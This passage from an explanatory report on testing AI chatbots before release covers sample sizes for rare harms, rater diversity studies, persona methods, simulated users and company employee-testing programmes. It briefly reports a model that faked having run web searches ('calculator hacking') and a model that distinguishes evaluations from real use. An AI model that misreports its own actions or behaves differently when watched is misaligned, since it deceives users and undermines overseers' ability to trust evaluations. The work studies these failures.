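When testers find no harm, a team can use the formula in reverse to estimate how common an undetected harm could still be. Suppose a harm occurs in a fraction r of sessions and observers always notice it. The chance that ten independent sessions all pass without it is (1 − r)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 26%. Ten sessions without the harm are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a harm that occurs in about a quarter of sessions. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such sessions. MeasuringU's *How Many People Do You Need to See Trip on Your Carpet* concludes that common problems are unlikely if five or ten people reveal none, provided that the people and tasks were representative.

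Many serious harms are rare. One that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 test conversations, and it takes 30,000 to raise the chance to 95%. If ten employees hold 20 conversations each, the chance is 2%. Yet the same harm would occur about 100 times a year in a service that handles a million conversations annually.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make this argument about language models in general in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model may behave safely throughout a small beta test and still fail once it handles billions of requests. Their version of the formula gives each query its own probability of producing a bad output, and the chance of at least one bad output is 1 minus the product of the chances that each query passes safely. Much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities,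 so they used the ten riskiest queries in a test set to forecast how risky the worst queries would be in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their predictions about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method requires test queries drawn from the same population as the real ones, and questions invented by employees are unlikely to meet that condition.

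Developers with an existing product can use real conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. The OpenAI study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They note that even a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. A small internal group therefore cannot measure such risks.

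### What language models do to the assumptions

The formula was developed for screens that behave the same way each time, but a language model's replies vary. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, applied the formula to this variation. They sent 5,694 safety-test prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. With five replies per prompt, 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe reply. In a separate run with 150 replies per prompt, 1,554 did. The overall share of unsafe replies was about 7.5% in both runs, so five replies per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate, but they missed about half of the prompts that could fail.

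The larger count may be somewhat too high, because another program judged the replies and its judgements matched a human's on only 80% of a sample of 200. A single misjudgement in 150 replies is enough to put a harmless prompt on the list. Still, the result supports resending a tester's exact words. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 20 tries, 20 repeats have a 64% chance of exposing it without more testers. Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a model to predict which prompts with five clean replies were most likely to fail later. The top tenth of its ranking contained 25% of the hidden failures, so a team with a limited budget could begin with questions that resemble known failures.

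Adding testers doesn't help if none of them can recognise the fault, because p is then zero and the formula gives zero for any number of testers. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In GPT-5.4 this happened in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations, roughly 21 times as often as their simulation had predicted. Their automated graders could read the model's reasoning, but a tester who sees only a plausible reply has almost no chance of spotting the deception.

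Colleagues' results are also probably not independent, because colleagues hear about one another's findings and may all have learned the same careful way of phrasing a question. If ten testers avoid a fault for the same reason, they count as one tester for that fault. Similarly, 20 conversations by one employee provide less evidence than 20 by different people, so the limit of 26% after ten clean sessions is too low when a few people supplied all ten.

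A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell real conversations from evaluations. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from standard evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real ones. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people informally trying out what the model could do, as a curious employee is likely to do. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but if it does, additional employees who ask similar questions will all see the same unrepresentative behaviour.

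Observers also notice different problems, even when they watch the same people. Fox describes a study in which four evaluators watched recordings of the same usability sessions and listed 93 problems between them. Only 20% of these appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one. A second observer can therefore find some of the problems that extra testers would reveal, at less cost. Fewer problems come to light when testers are reluctant to report them. If testers working alone keep half of what they notice to themselves, a p of 0.31 falls to 0.155, and the chance that five of them will reveal a problem drops from 84% to 57%.

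Holmes, Moorhead and colleagues (2019), in *Usability testing of a healthcare chatbot*, tried to measure directly how many testers a chatbot needs. Thirty participants tested WeightMentor, a chatbot that predated today's language models and helped people keep weight off. They rated its usability highly and identified 53 problems. The researchers counted how many new problems each successive person added and concluded that it takes about 26 people to find most of them. Their estimate could not exceed the 30 people they tested, and with 60 they might well have arrived at a higher number.

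It is often easier for teams to raise p than to add testers. Suppose that one tester in five would think to ask the benefits chatbot about a change in the household, that 70% of its replies to such questions are misleading, and that an observer notices the resulting misunderstanding half the time. Then p is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.07, and five testers have a 30% chance of revealing the problem. If the moderator gives everyone a task about a household change, p rises to 0.35 and the chance of discovery to 88%. Without that task, the team would need 30 testers to do as well. But the team can write the task only if someone already suspects that household changes cause trouble, so testers also need a free task.

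## Experiments on whether different people notice different problems

The recruitment calculation supports recruiting a diverse group only if people from different backgrounds notice different faults. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which many people rate the same chatbot reply or image. These experiments show how people judge a problem they have been shown, but a tester of the benefits chatbot must also find the problem. Experiments on the errors engineers make and the places where users get stuck are closer to that situation.

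### How people rate the same reply

Safety ratings usually come from three to five people per conversation, which is too few to compare groups. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a single "yes" counted as that rater judging the conversation unsafe. After the researchers dropped 19 raters whose work looked careless, 57 women and 47 men remained, with at least 13 people in each of five racial or ethnic categories. The researchers also had 173 people in the United States and India each rate part of a second set of 990 conversations.

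Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both sets together. In one conversation, a user says they are searching for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. The researchers suggest that generations of racist violence against Black Americans explain the difference.

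This conversation was picked to illustrate disagreement, so most others probably divide people less sharply. It still helps show how a team should handle its testers' verdicts. If one objection is enough to flag the reply, five white testers have an 89% chance of catching it (1 − 0.64⁵), and five Black testers almost 100%. If the team takes a majority vote, five white testers will call the reply unsafe only 25% of the time, and five Black testers 84%. In a mixed group that votes, the people who saw the problem may be outvoted. An ethical review that recruits a diverse group should therefore look into each objection rather than average them.

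In-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations as the DICES raters and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they were bound to spot more breaches of them, and their labels are not necessarily right. But the majority vote of a large, varied crowd clearly doesn't include everything a specialist would report.

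DIVE, a successor to DICES, does the same for images. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, along with their prompts. They rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

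The differences between broad groups were statistically significant but small. For a randomly chosen woman and man, the probability that the woman gave the higher score for harm to herself was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For a Black and a white rater it was 0.57, and for raters from the youngest and oldest age bands it was 0.503. The gaps were even smaller when people rated harm to others.

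Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the first panel would usually score as unsafe and the second as safe. Among 450 images concerning bias, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the other panel passed, or about 6%. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed. Flagging an extra 6% would be valuable in a test of the benefits chatbot, but the great majority of images showed no such consistent difference. An ordinary sample might show even fewer such differences, because the researchers had favoured images on which trained raters already disagreed.

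DIVE also compares its varied raters with people trained in safety policy, and its result conflicts with that of DICES. The trained raters passed many images that the varied raters found harmful, especially images concerning bias. One reason may be that the researchers counted the higher of each person's two scores, which makes the varied raters look stricter. The researchers also did not know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether training or background explained the gap.

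### How much members of a group differ from one another

A team with room for ten testers may have only one or two people from any group, so it matters how much members of a group agree with one another. Agreement among all the DIVE raters was only 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

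The ratio was 1.04 for women and about the same for the youngest age band, so knowing that a rater is a woman or in that age band does little to help predict their verdicts. It was highest, at about 1.4, for young Black raters, but agreement was low to begin with, so two young Black testers could still easily give different verdicts on the same image. For example, if members of a group agreed with outsiders at 0.24, a ratio of 1.4 would mean that they agreed with one another at only about 0.34.

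Homan and colleagues studied the same question in the DICES ratings using a series of statistical models. The simplest used only the identity of the rater and of the conversation, and it accounted for about 59% of the variation in the ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%. A small rise is expected, since the simplest model already gave each rater a personal baseline, which would absorb any difference between groups. Without those baselines, the demographic characteristics and phase together accounted for 28% of the variation, or 30% when the model allowed race to interact with the others. Demographics alone must explain less than that, because the figure includes the effect of phase, and the phases used partly different conversations.

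Neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations did. Homan and colleagues estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation as unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to do so. A team that recruited "an Asian woman" could therefore get a tester inclined to flag either more or fewer conversations. Some groups were very small, with only ten Indigenous raters. The researchers also report a strong effect of age, but their text and a figure caption contradict each other on its direction.

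Not all of this disagreement reflects different perspectives. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes, inattention and badly designed questions. Asking the same people to rate again some weeks later would have helped, because raters who change their answers at random are not expressing a group's view.

One person therefore cannot represent a group. In the lynching example, 30% of the Black raters did not call the reply unsafe, so a team with a single Black tester would have had a 30% chance of hearing no objection from that tester, and might have taken the silence for approval. An objection from one tester is good evidence that a problem exists for somebody, but if that tester doesn't object, the team learns very little about the group.

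### Engineers who make different errors

Diversity can help even when no group is better than another at finding faults. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers, most from a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the sort of biographical details found on a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

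The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received sound training data, and the other three received data with a skewed selection of people. Of those three, one got nothing else, one also got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got both the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting skewed samples.

Skewed data caused most of the bias in the predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs. But engineers from the same demographic group, especially the same gender, tended to make the same errors, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman worked better than averaging those of two men.

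Suppose two engineers make predictions whose errors have the same variance (a measure of how widely they scatter) and a correlation of ρ. If their predictions are averaged, the error variance is multiplied by (1 + ρ)/2. With a correlation of 0.8, 90% of the variance remains, but with a correlation of 0.2, only 60% does. Averaging therefore works better for engineers whose errors are less correlated, even if they are individually no more accurate.

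The same reasoning applies to testers. If two people each have a probability p = 0.3 of finding a problem, the chance that both miss it is (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is now the correlation between their results. The pair finds the problem 51% of the time if their results are independent, about 40% if the correlation is 0.5, and only 30%, the same as one tester, if they always find and miss the same things. This is a better argument for a diverse group than the idea that people from minorities have a special talent for spotting harm, and it doesn't make them responsible for the team's ethics.

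The experiment supports this argument only indirectly, because the engineers wrote programs rather than testing them. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment is better evidence about gender than about ethnicity. The summary of the results also doesn't give the size of the correlation within groups, and a small correlation would make little difference to a team of ten.

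The reminder made the programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing random variation rather than bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most who received it didn't follow its advice and wrote worse programs than those who had received only the reminder. Engineers who received sound data also worked longer on their programs, which was unexpected, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the improvement. A team that suspects its data is skewed should probably repair the data before worrying about who is testing.

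### Users who get stuck in different places

People may also run into different problems because they approach software differently. GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) is a method for finding faults that affect some of these approaches more than others. It covers five problem-solving styles: attitude to risk, confidence with computers, reasons for using technology, how much information people gather before acting, and whether they learn step by step or by tinkering. Earlier research had linked these styles to gender.

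*Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports 16 experiments with 1,016 people. Each experiment concerned one of the 18 guidelines by Amershi and colleagues (two further experiments failed a check). Participants read descriptions of two office products with AI features, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. They rated each product on ten statements, such as "I would feel in control while using the product", and answered a 36-item survey of their problem-solving styles. The researchers then split the participants at the median for each style and compared the halves.

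One experiment tested the guideline that a system should show information relevant to the user's current task, using one product that followed the guideline and one that broke it. Risk-averse people felt less certain than risk-tolerant people about both products, by 1.7 points on a seven-point scale for the one that followed the guideline and 1.3 points for the one that broke it. One risk-averse participant said the product with the recommended feature "feels a bit more intrusive" and worried about where it was getting its data. A team of risk-tolerant testers might well have reported the feature as an improvement.

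Across all the experiments, Anderson and colleagues counted 112 differences between people with opposite styles, but chance alone could produce nearly 80 at the usual 5% threshold. The 16 experiments, ten statements and five styles gave 800 possible places to find a difference, and the researchers looked at two products in each. The direction of the differences is more convincing, because in 95 of the 112 cases the lower ratings came from people at the same end of the scales, such as the risk-averse and the less confident, and chance would not produce that pattern. However, cautious people may give any new product lower ratings without having noticed a particular fault, and the participants had only read about these products.

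The experiments also show that gender is a poor proxy for style. About 51% of the women had at least three of the five styles at the cautious end, compared with 34% of the men. A team that recruits one woman to test as a cautious user therefore has roughly an even chance of getting one. It would do better to give its colleagues the survey and choose testers by their answers.

### Playing the part of another user

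With GenderMag, a team can also test without recruiting users. A tester or a model plays the part of a persona, an invented user with a described background and aims. "Abi" is at the cautious end of all five styles, "Tim" is at the other end, and "Pat" has a mixture. A team can change a persona's age, job and pronouns but not the styles.

The team chooses a task and works through it one step at a time. At each step, it asks whether Abi would have this goal in mind, whether Abi would take the intended action, and whether Abi would then know that the action was right. The team records every "no" or "maybe" and the reason for it. If the reason involves one of Abi's styles, the team has found an "inclusivity bug", GenderMag's term for a fault that puts some kinds of user at a disadvantage.

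Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025), in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, watched three teams use the method on their own AI products: an explanation of a game-playing program, a frost warning for vineyards and an irrigation planner. The teams' 13 members, nine men and four women, listed 83 faults in the information that the AI showed to users and fixed 47 of them. In the irrigation planner, clicking on a plot sometimes produced no visible change. The team expected that Abi, here a 49-year-old farm manager, would blame himself and might give up. Some users of GOV.UK Chat had similarly assumed that a wrong answer must be their own fault.

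But the teams could only give Abi thoughts that they had themselves. In the first five sessions they found 54 faults but never considered that Abi might not believe the AI. The researchers then made teams consider each step twice, once for an Abi who believed the AI and once for an Abi who doubted it. The frost-warning team soon found that its product gave users who doubted the AI nothing to do. "The assumption is that you believe me," one member said. A sceptical farmer would probably have raised this problem in the first session.

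The 83 faults are also predictions, since no farmer used the products during these sessions. The researchers took part in the search for faults, and no team repeated the search without a persona for comparison. All three teams chose Abi to save time, so they may have missed problems that affect people like Tim.

In one case, real users tried the fixes. Anderson and colleagues report that Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, gave the game explanation to 69 people with no formal training in AI. Half saw the original version and half saw the repaired one. Those who saw the repaired version understood the program's reasoning significantly better, and the gap between women's and men's scores narrowed, but they were no better at predicting the program's next move. All five researchers from the study of the three teams also worked on this experiment,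 so it was not an independent check. Still, it suggests that a mostly male team improved its product for real users by imagining a different user, though it is hard to say from one product and one persona whether this would hold for others. Salesforce has also had employees play personas.

### Language models as simulated users

A language model can play a persona whenever and as often as a team likes. Suppose the benefits service describes a home carer who speaks English as a second language, rarely uses chatbots and gives up after four exchanges. She wants to know whether her brother's arrival affects her food benefits. A model receives this description and writes her first question. The benefits chatbot replies, the model writes a follow-up in character, and the exchange continues until she has her answer or gives up. Another model then judges whether she succeeded. Software repeats this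 for every persona and compares the results with the thresholds for release.

*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a system of this kind with 108 scenarios. Its personas differ in role, knowledge, language, patience and manner (sceptical or impatient, for example), and each has a goal, such as finding information or getting something done. The system also includes two other tests. In one, the assistant answers a fixed set of questions, and in the other, a model improvises follow-ups to a starting question.

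The personas found failures that the fixed questions could not. In one scenario, a persona asks which option has the highest score and then tells the assistant to apply it to a project. The assistant names the right option but then explains where to find the settings instead of applying it. A check of single answers would pass the first reply and miss the failure to complete the task. The assistant failed this way in 23% of the scenarios that combined a question with an action. Quality scores from the different tests were almost unrelated within a single run, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.14, so good answers to standard questions did not predict success with the personas.

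Over about two weeks of repairs, the share of persona scenarios that the assistant passed rose from about 57% to 70%. One full run cost $0.17, which Maiorano estimates is 6,272 times less than human evaluation. The higher pass rate is encouraging but hard to interpret, since the developers were repairing faults that the same simulated users had exposed. Maiorano compared the scoring of single answers with human judgement in 60 cases but refined the scoring of the persona conversations over successive rounds. Real users may have benefited less than the simulated ones.

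Maiorano's earlier gate for a marketing assistant shows how scores become a decision. The software promotes a build only if all of the following hold:

- At least 80% of tasks succeed.
- At least 90% of research conversations keep their context.
- At least 95% of safety tests pass.
- At least 80% of the answers that need evidence cite it.
- At least 95% of replies arrive within 15 seconds.

If a score falls below 70% of its target, the software rejects the build instead of holding it for the engineers. For cited evidence, that cutoff is 56%. Both builds the gate rejected had failed on cited evidence, and it would have promoted them without that measure. The gate can't catch problems that nobody has chosen to measure. Developers can also change its thresholds. In the later system, they raised the limit on reply time to 25 seconds as the question bank grew.

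None of this shows that a model can represent a particular group's views. Rastogi and colleagues tested that directly by asking a small open model, a version of Google's Gemma, to rate the DIVE images as a member of each of the 30 groups. When the prompt described no identity, the model's scores were almost unrelated to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.02. Describing an identity raised the correlation to 0.23, which is still low, and adding examples of human ratings did not improve it further. Larger models may do better. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate people, includes 27,748 questions from the larger DICES set. Each has an average of 72 human answers, which is enough to compare a model with the full spread of opinion and not only the average.

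The spread of answers matters because a model may get a group's average right and still make its members too alike. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that both misportrayal and flattening result from how developers train models. Training text rarely identifies its author, so when a prompt asks for the view of a blind person, a model may draw on what sighted people write about blindness. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favours a typical answer over the range of answers that members of a group would give.

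They tested the argument on four models, in studies with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities, and found evidence of both problems. Some changes to the prompts and settings reduced the problems but did not remove them. They also object to identity prompts on principle, because such prompts imply that identity determines a person's opinions. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may imitate groups more accurately. But people in DICES and DIVE often disagreed with members of their own group, so a simulated "Black tester" with one consistent opinion would misrepresent the group even if that opinion were the most common one in it.

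For ordinary tasks, the evidence on simulated users is mixed. Maiorano cites a benchmark, SimulatorArena, in which simulators with a user profile reached a correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings. But the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment did better than real ones. A simulated user may do unrealistically well because it is given the whole situation and describes it clearly, while the real home carer may not know that her brother's arrival is the fact that matters.

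Simulation can replace much of the repetition in testing. It can retry every known problem after each change, ask a question in fifty ways and hold long conversations that would bore an employee. It can also catch obvious faults before anyone spends an hour in a session. It cannot show that a group of people would accept a reply, how often customers will be confused, or what they will believe afterwards. The mail-room tester thought she had reported her brother's arrival because the chatbot thanked her for the information. A simulated user with the same question would probably have received the same accurate answer, and the judging model would have recorded a success. Now that she has exposed the misunderstanding, the team can write a persona who believes that telling the chatbot is enough, and run it against every new version.

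## What companies report from testing with their own employees

Several companies have asked employees to try AI systems before release, and Google, Salesforce and the Canadian telecoms company TELUS have described their programmes publicly. Unlike raters in an experiment, employees may have some say over the product they judge. The companies' accounts cover what an organisation does with its testers' findings and whether anyone can insist that problems be fixed, which the experiments left out.

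### Google Assistant

Google had a group of employees check how its voice assistant handled questions about race and gender before launching it in 2016. They found 28 problems, according to *How This Google Team Is Trying to Make the Company's Products More Inclusive* (Abril, 2019). The assistant didn't recognize the significance of Black History Month or Hispanic Heritage Month. It sometimes used the wrong pronouns, for instance by assuming that doctors were men. It also responded poorly when someone came out as gay.

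Testers would find this last problem only if they thought of confiding in a voice assistant and then saw that a reply can hurt without containing a factual error. A varied group may well be better at both. But Google had pointed its testers towards race and gender, which made such faults easier to find. A set task about a household change would similarly help testers find faults in the benefits chatbot. The figure of 28 is also hard to judge without knowing how many people tested the Assistant, or how many similar problems the public found after the launch.

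Abril credits the test to Google's product inclusion team but dates the team's beginnings to 2017, so an informal forerunner probably ran it. The team grew out of a side project by Annie Jean-Baptiste, who worked on diversity in Google's human resources department. *How Annie Jean-Baptiste pushes Google to build more inclusive products* (Hinchliffe and McGlauflin, 2022) describes some of the changes she and her colleagues made to the Assistant, such as choosing replies to remove and teaching it to answer requests for a fact about Pride or Black Lives Matter. Neither account links the changes to the 28 problems, so it is unclear how many Google fixed before the launch. Removing a reply works more reliably in a system with prepared answers than in a chatbot built on a language model, which may give the same answer in other words.

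The link between feedback and product changes is clearer for Google Assistant's voices, though the change was small. Google had decided that the Assistant should present itself as gender neutral. Reeve, in *Creating an inclusive virtual voice assistant*, interviewed its policy lead, who said that "the Google community" had warned against labels that reinforced stereotypes of male and female voices. The company therefore named the voices "Voice I" and "Voice II". Built In's *The Secrets of Representative Product Design* credits the feedback to "inclusion champions", employees who volunteer to test the company's products, and describes settings in which each voice has a colour instead of a number.

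An employee's question can also prompt testing with diverse users. Digital Trends' *Google reveals 2,000-person diversity and inclusion product team* (2020) traces the programme to an email from Peter Sherman, an engineer who worked on image quality for the Pixel phone. He had noticed that the camera could distinguish between two white people in the test lab but did not necessarily render everyone's skin accurately. He asked Jean-Baptiste what process would keep his product free of bias, and she found that none existed. Engineers then tuned the camera's sensors using people with a wide range of skin colours.

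### What the 0.0002% figure leaves out

Google also published a figure for its results in *Products that work for you, no matter who you are* (January 2020). Jean-Baptiste wrote there that employees had stress-tested the Assistant before its launch and drawn up a list of words to exclude. "As a result", she continued, less than 0.0002% of daily queries, or fewer than two in a million, "are marked as offensive". But Google didn't give the rate for the same Assistant without the employees' work, so the figure doesn't show how much that work helped.

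The figure is hard to interpret. It is unclear who marks a query as offensive, and whether the mark refers to the user's words or the Assistant's. Many people ask voice assistants about things like the weather, which rarely cause offence. Suppose that one query in 10,000 touches on someone's identity. A million queries would include 100 of these, and if two of them were marked offensive, the rate among identity-related queries would be 2%. If only one offended user in ten reported it, the true rate would be 20%. A list of forbidden words also does not prevent most of the problems that Abril describes, since an assistant can call every doctor "he" without using an offensive word.

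Google could have obtained a baseline without exposing users to the worse version. It could have run the same sample of past queries through the Assistant with and without the employees' fixes, then had people rate the replies without knowing which version produced them.

### Advice that product teams could decline

The product inclusion team had only four members in 2019, but it had given 80 internal talks, trained 35 directors and executives, and recruited thousands of employees to test products. Jean-Baptiste told Digital Trends that teams had paused and reworked products before launch, but that she had no "red button" to stop a release if a team declined to do so.

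Abril reports that many product leads adopted the team's ideas voluntarily, but only employees whose jobs depended on inclusion work were accountable for it. Critics thought this was the programme's main weakness. Erica Joy Baker, a former Google engineer, said each group needed someone with enough standing to insist on priorities and warn of the consequences of ignoring them. Kellie McElhaney of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted middle managers to have incentives tied to inclusion work, and thought Google had mostly reacted to scandals.

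Google's own staff largely agreed about how the system worked. Liane Aihara, who managed a team that applied user feedback to Android and Pixel devices, said that if there were five things to do, she asked her team to do at least one. This is a sensible way to introduce busy engineers to a new habit, but it would be a poor requirement for releasing a product, because a team under deadline will probably pick the easiest of the five, which may not prevent the most harm.

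By 2022, Jean-Baptiste was a director with a full-time team, and other inclusion staff worked elsewhere in the company. She told Hinchliffe and McGlauflin that Google had made the most progress in hardware. Most of her work was on consumer products and was separate from Google's disputes over AI ethics, so the programme's successes with cameras are only indirect evidence about AI systems.

### Later changes to Google's programme

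Google once described this work in openly political terms. Its *Building for everyone, with everyone* defines product inclusion and equity as "centering the most marginalized voices" at every phase. It also advises that employees take part only by choice and receive recognition for it.

In February 2025, Google dropped its goal of hiring more people from underrepresented groups and began reviewing its diversity programmes, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management. It kept internal groups such as the Black Googler Network and the Disability Alliance, which it has said inform product decisions. Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team's mission statement, removing equity focus* reports that Google also removed terms such as "underrepresented groups" from its Responsible AI team's web page.

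Some of the changes in 2025 affected internal research. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google employees had told colleagues who did user research around its devices to remove language about diversity, equity and inclusion from their studies or restrict access to the documents. The researchers received a list of words to replace. They were told to use "build for all" or "universal design" instead of terms like "product equity and inclusion", and to correct old studies as well as new ones. The report relies on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the instructions and covers only research on devices.

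The restricted documents could matter more than the new wording, because later reviewers need to know what earlier testers found. A designer who can't open a five-year-old study may repeat the mistake it recorded. Replacing general terms need not change what testers look for, and it does less damage as long as researchers can still record which people had the problem. If "screen-reader users could not finish" became "some users could not finish", the next team would not know whom to recruit.

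Employee testing itself seems to have continued under another name. Google's *Building for everyone*, an undated page written no earlier than 2023, describes a Universal Product Development programme in which more than 2,000 employees take part in research, product feedback and adversarial testing. Google says they have "significantly influenced" the development of over 200 products and features, which could mean anything from a new label to a cancelled launch. A better example from the page is Guided Frame, a feature that uses sounds and vibrations to help blind people take selfies. Google built it with a group of blind and low-vision employees, who could try it for its real purpose without having to imagine someone else's difficulty.

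### Salesforce's Trust Testing

Salesforce sells software for sales and customer service. When it launched Agentforce for Service, which can answer questions and act partly on its own, it wanted to find subtle biases that its usual tests might miss. In what it calls Trust Testing, Salesforce recruits testers from its worldwide staff through its employee networks, known as Equality Groups, and looks for people with different languages, cultures, professions and disabilities. According to Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*, 60% of employees participate in these networks. This gives Salesforce a large pool of testers, but it may miss employees who prefer to keep their background private at work.

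Each tester creates a persona with a background, difficulties and aims, and plays that person in a realistic exchange with the system. Salesforce's examples include a teacher from India who moves between English and Hindi, and a non-binary software engineer in a Japanese company. Salesforce argues that personas free testers from having to represent their whole demographic group. This is a fair response to the disagreement within groups that DICES and DIVE found. But the method works best when testers share something important with the people they play. Someone who has never lived in Japan can only guess what would make the engineer distrust a reply, just as the GenderMag teams never imagined an Abi who doubted the AI. Salesforce says the personas reflect testers' own experience but doesn't say how closely.

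Salesforce divides its findings into four areas, the first of which is varieties of English. Testers noticed that the system responded inconsistently to different dialects, and the company says users in India, Australia and Britain now get replies that fit local vocabulary. In Indian English, for example, "I passed out in 2019" usually means that the speaker graduated, but an agent could mistake it for a medical complaint.

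The second area is conversations that mix languages or depart from standard grammar, which Salesforce says the system now handles better. The third is identity, where the company changed how the system deals with disclosures, such as "partner" rather than "spouse", so that it makes fewer assumptions. The last is a more general lesson that a technically correct answer is not always enough to earn a user's trust.

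These findings are plausible, and the first three are specific enough for another company to test. But Salesforce doesn't say how many people took part, how many problems they found or how many were fixed, and it doesn't show any replies from before and after a change. Readers can't tell whether problems with dialect affected one conversation in ten or one in a thousand, or whether an automated test with Indian English phrases would have found them just as quickly.

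Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted to an international reporting scheme for AI developers, includes two reductions in harmful outputs but credits neither to Employee Trust Testing. The company describes that program separately and gives no figures for it. By September 2024, Salesforce had run 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises. It reports that pre-launch testing cut toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35% in a marketing feature, and that work with a partner company cut biased outputs in generated content from 69% to 4%. Salesforce gives no starting point for the 35% reduction, so it could mean a fall from 20% of outputs to 13%, or from 2% to 1.3%.

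Trust testing and red teaming are easy to confuse because the company's descriptions of them overlap. *From Code to Conscience*, an interview with Paula Goldman, the company's head of ethical and humane use, describes trust testing as diverse teams trying to break a product, which sounds much like red teaming. The company's main account of trust testing instead emphasises ordinary conversations in character.

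### How findings enter Salesforce's review

Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) describes the company's Trusted AI Review. A product team first answers questions about its plans, and the answers produce a score that determines whether the product needs closer attention. If it does, a specialist from the ethics office studies the technology and its intended audience, lists possible harms, and assesses each one with and without safeguards. A separate team tests the safeguards if needed.

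Reviewers file ethical problems as bugs in the same system that engineers use for security and technical faults. Each bug has an owner, a severity score and a deadline based on that score. An unresolved bug can delay or block a launch. In principle, this answers the main complaint about Google's programme. If a tester finds that Agentforce assumes every customer's partner is of the opposite sex, the responsible engineer can't just leave the finding in a slide deck. The company does not give an example of a launch that an ethical bug blocked.

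Its two case studies suggest that reviews usually end in approval with conditions. One concerned an agent that emails potential customers. Reviewers found that its messages sat in separate customer records, so managers could not easily see what the agent was doing overall, and better oversight tools were still in development. The other concerned a feature that summarises students' records for their advisers. Reviewers worried that it might repeat stereotypes from advisers' notes. Salesforce tested it for bias, and reviewers suggested more testing by the ethics team, but the feature was approved with its safeguards. Neither case study mentions Trust Testing, so it is unclear how often findings from employees reach the review stage.

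In the financial year that ended in January 2026, Salesforce reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 features for customers, according to its *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*. Before release, product teams should confirm in a standard record that they have followed the company's AI rules. The report lists employee trust testing and red teaming among the activities that complement the reviews. The totals count reviews rather than rounds of employee testing. Automated triage decides which cases get a deeper review, and many low-risk ones may have involved no testers.

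The counts also don't measure how strict the reviews were, since each review adds one to the total whether or not it changed a product. The accounting firm EY checked selected environmental and employee data in the report, but not the figures on AI. Salesforce's *Trust in the Era of Agents*, which introduces the company's second AI report, adds that several of its AI products gained certification under ISO 42001, a standard for AI management, but a company can follow a sound procedure and still recruit testers who miss the harm.

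### TELUS's purple teams

In cybersecurity, a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. TELUS combines the two roles in "purple teaming" sessions. According to its *Building responsible AI together* (2025), anyone in the company can be invited to these sessions, whatever their expertise, where they join developers, security staff, and specialists in privacy and data ethics.

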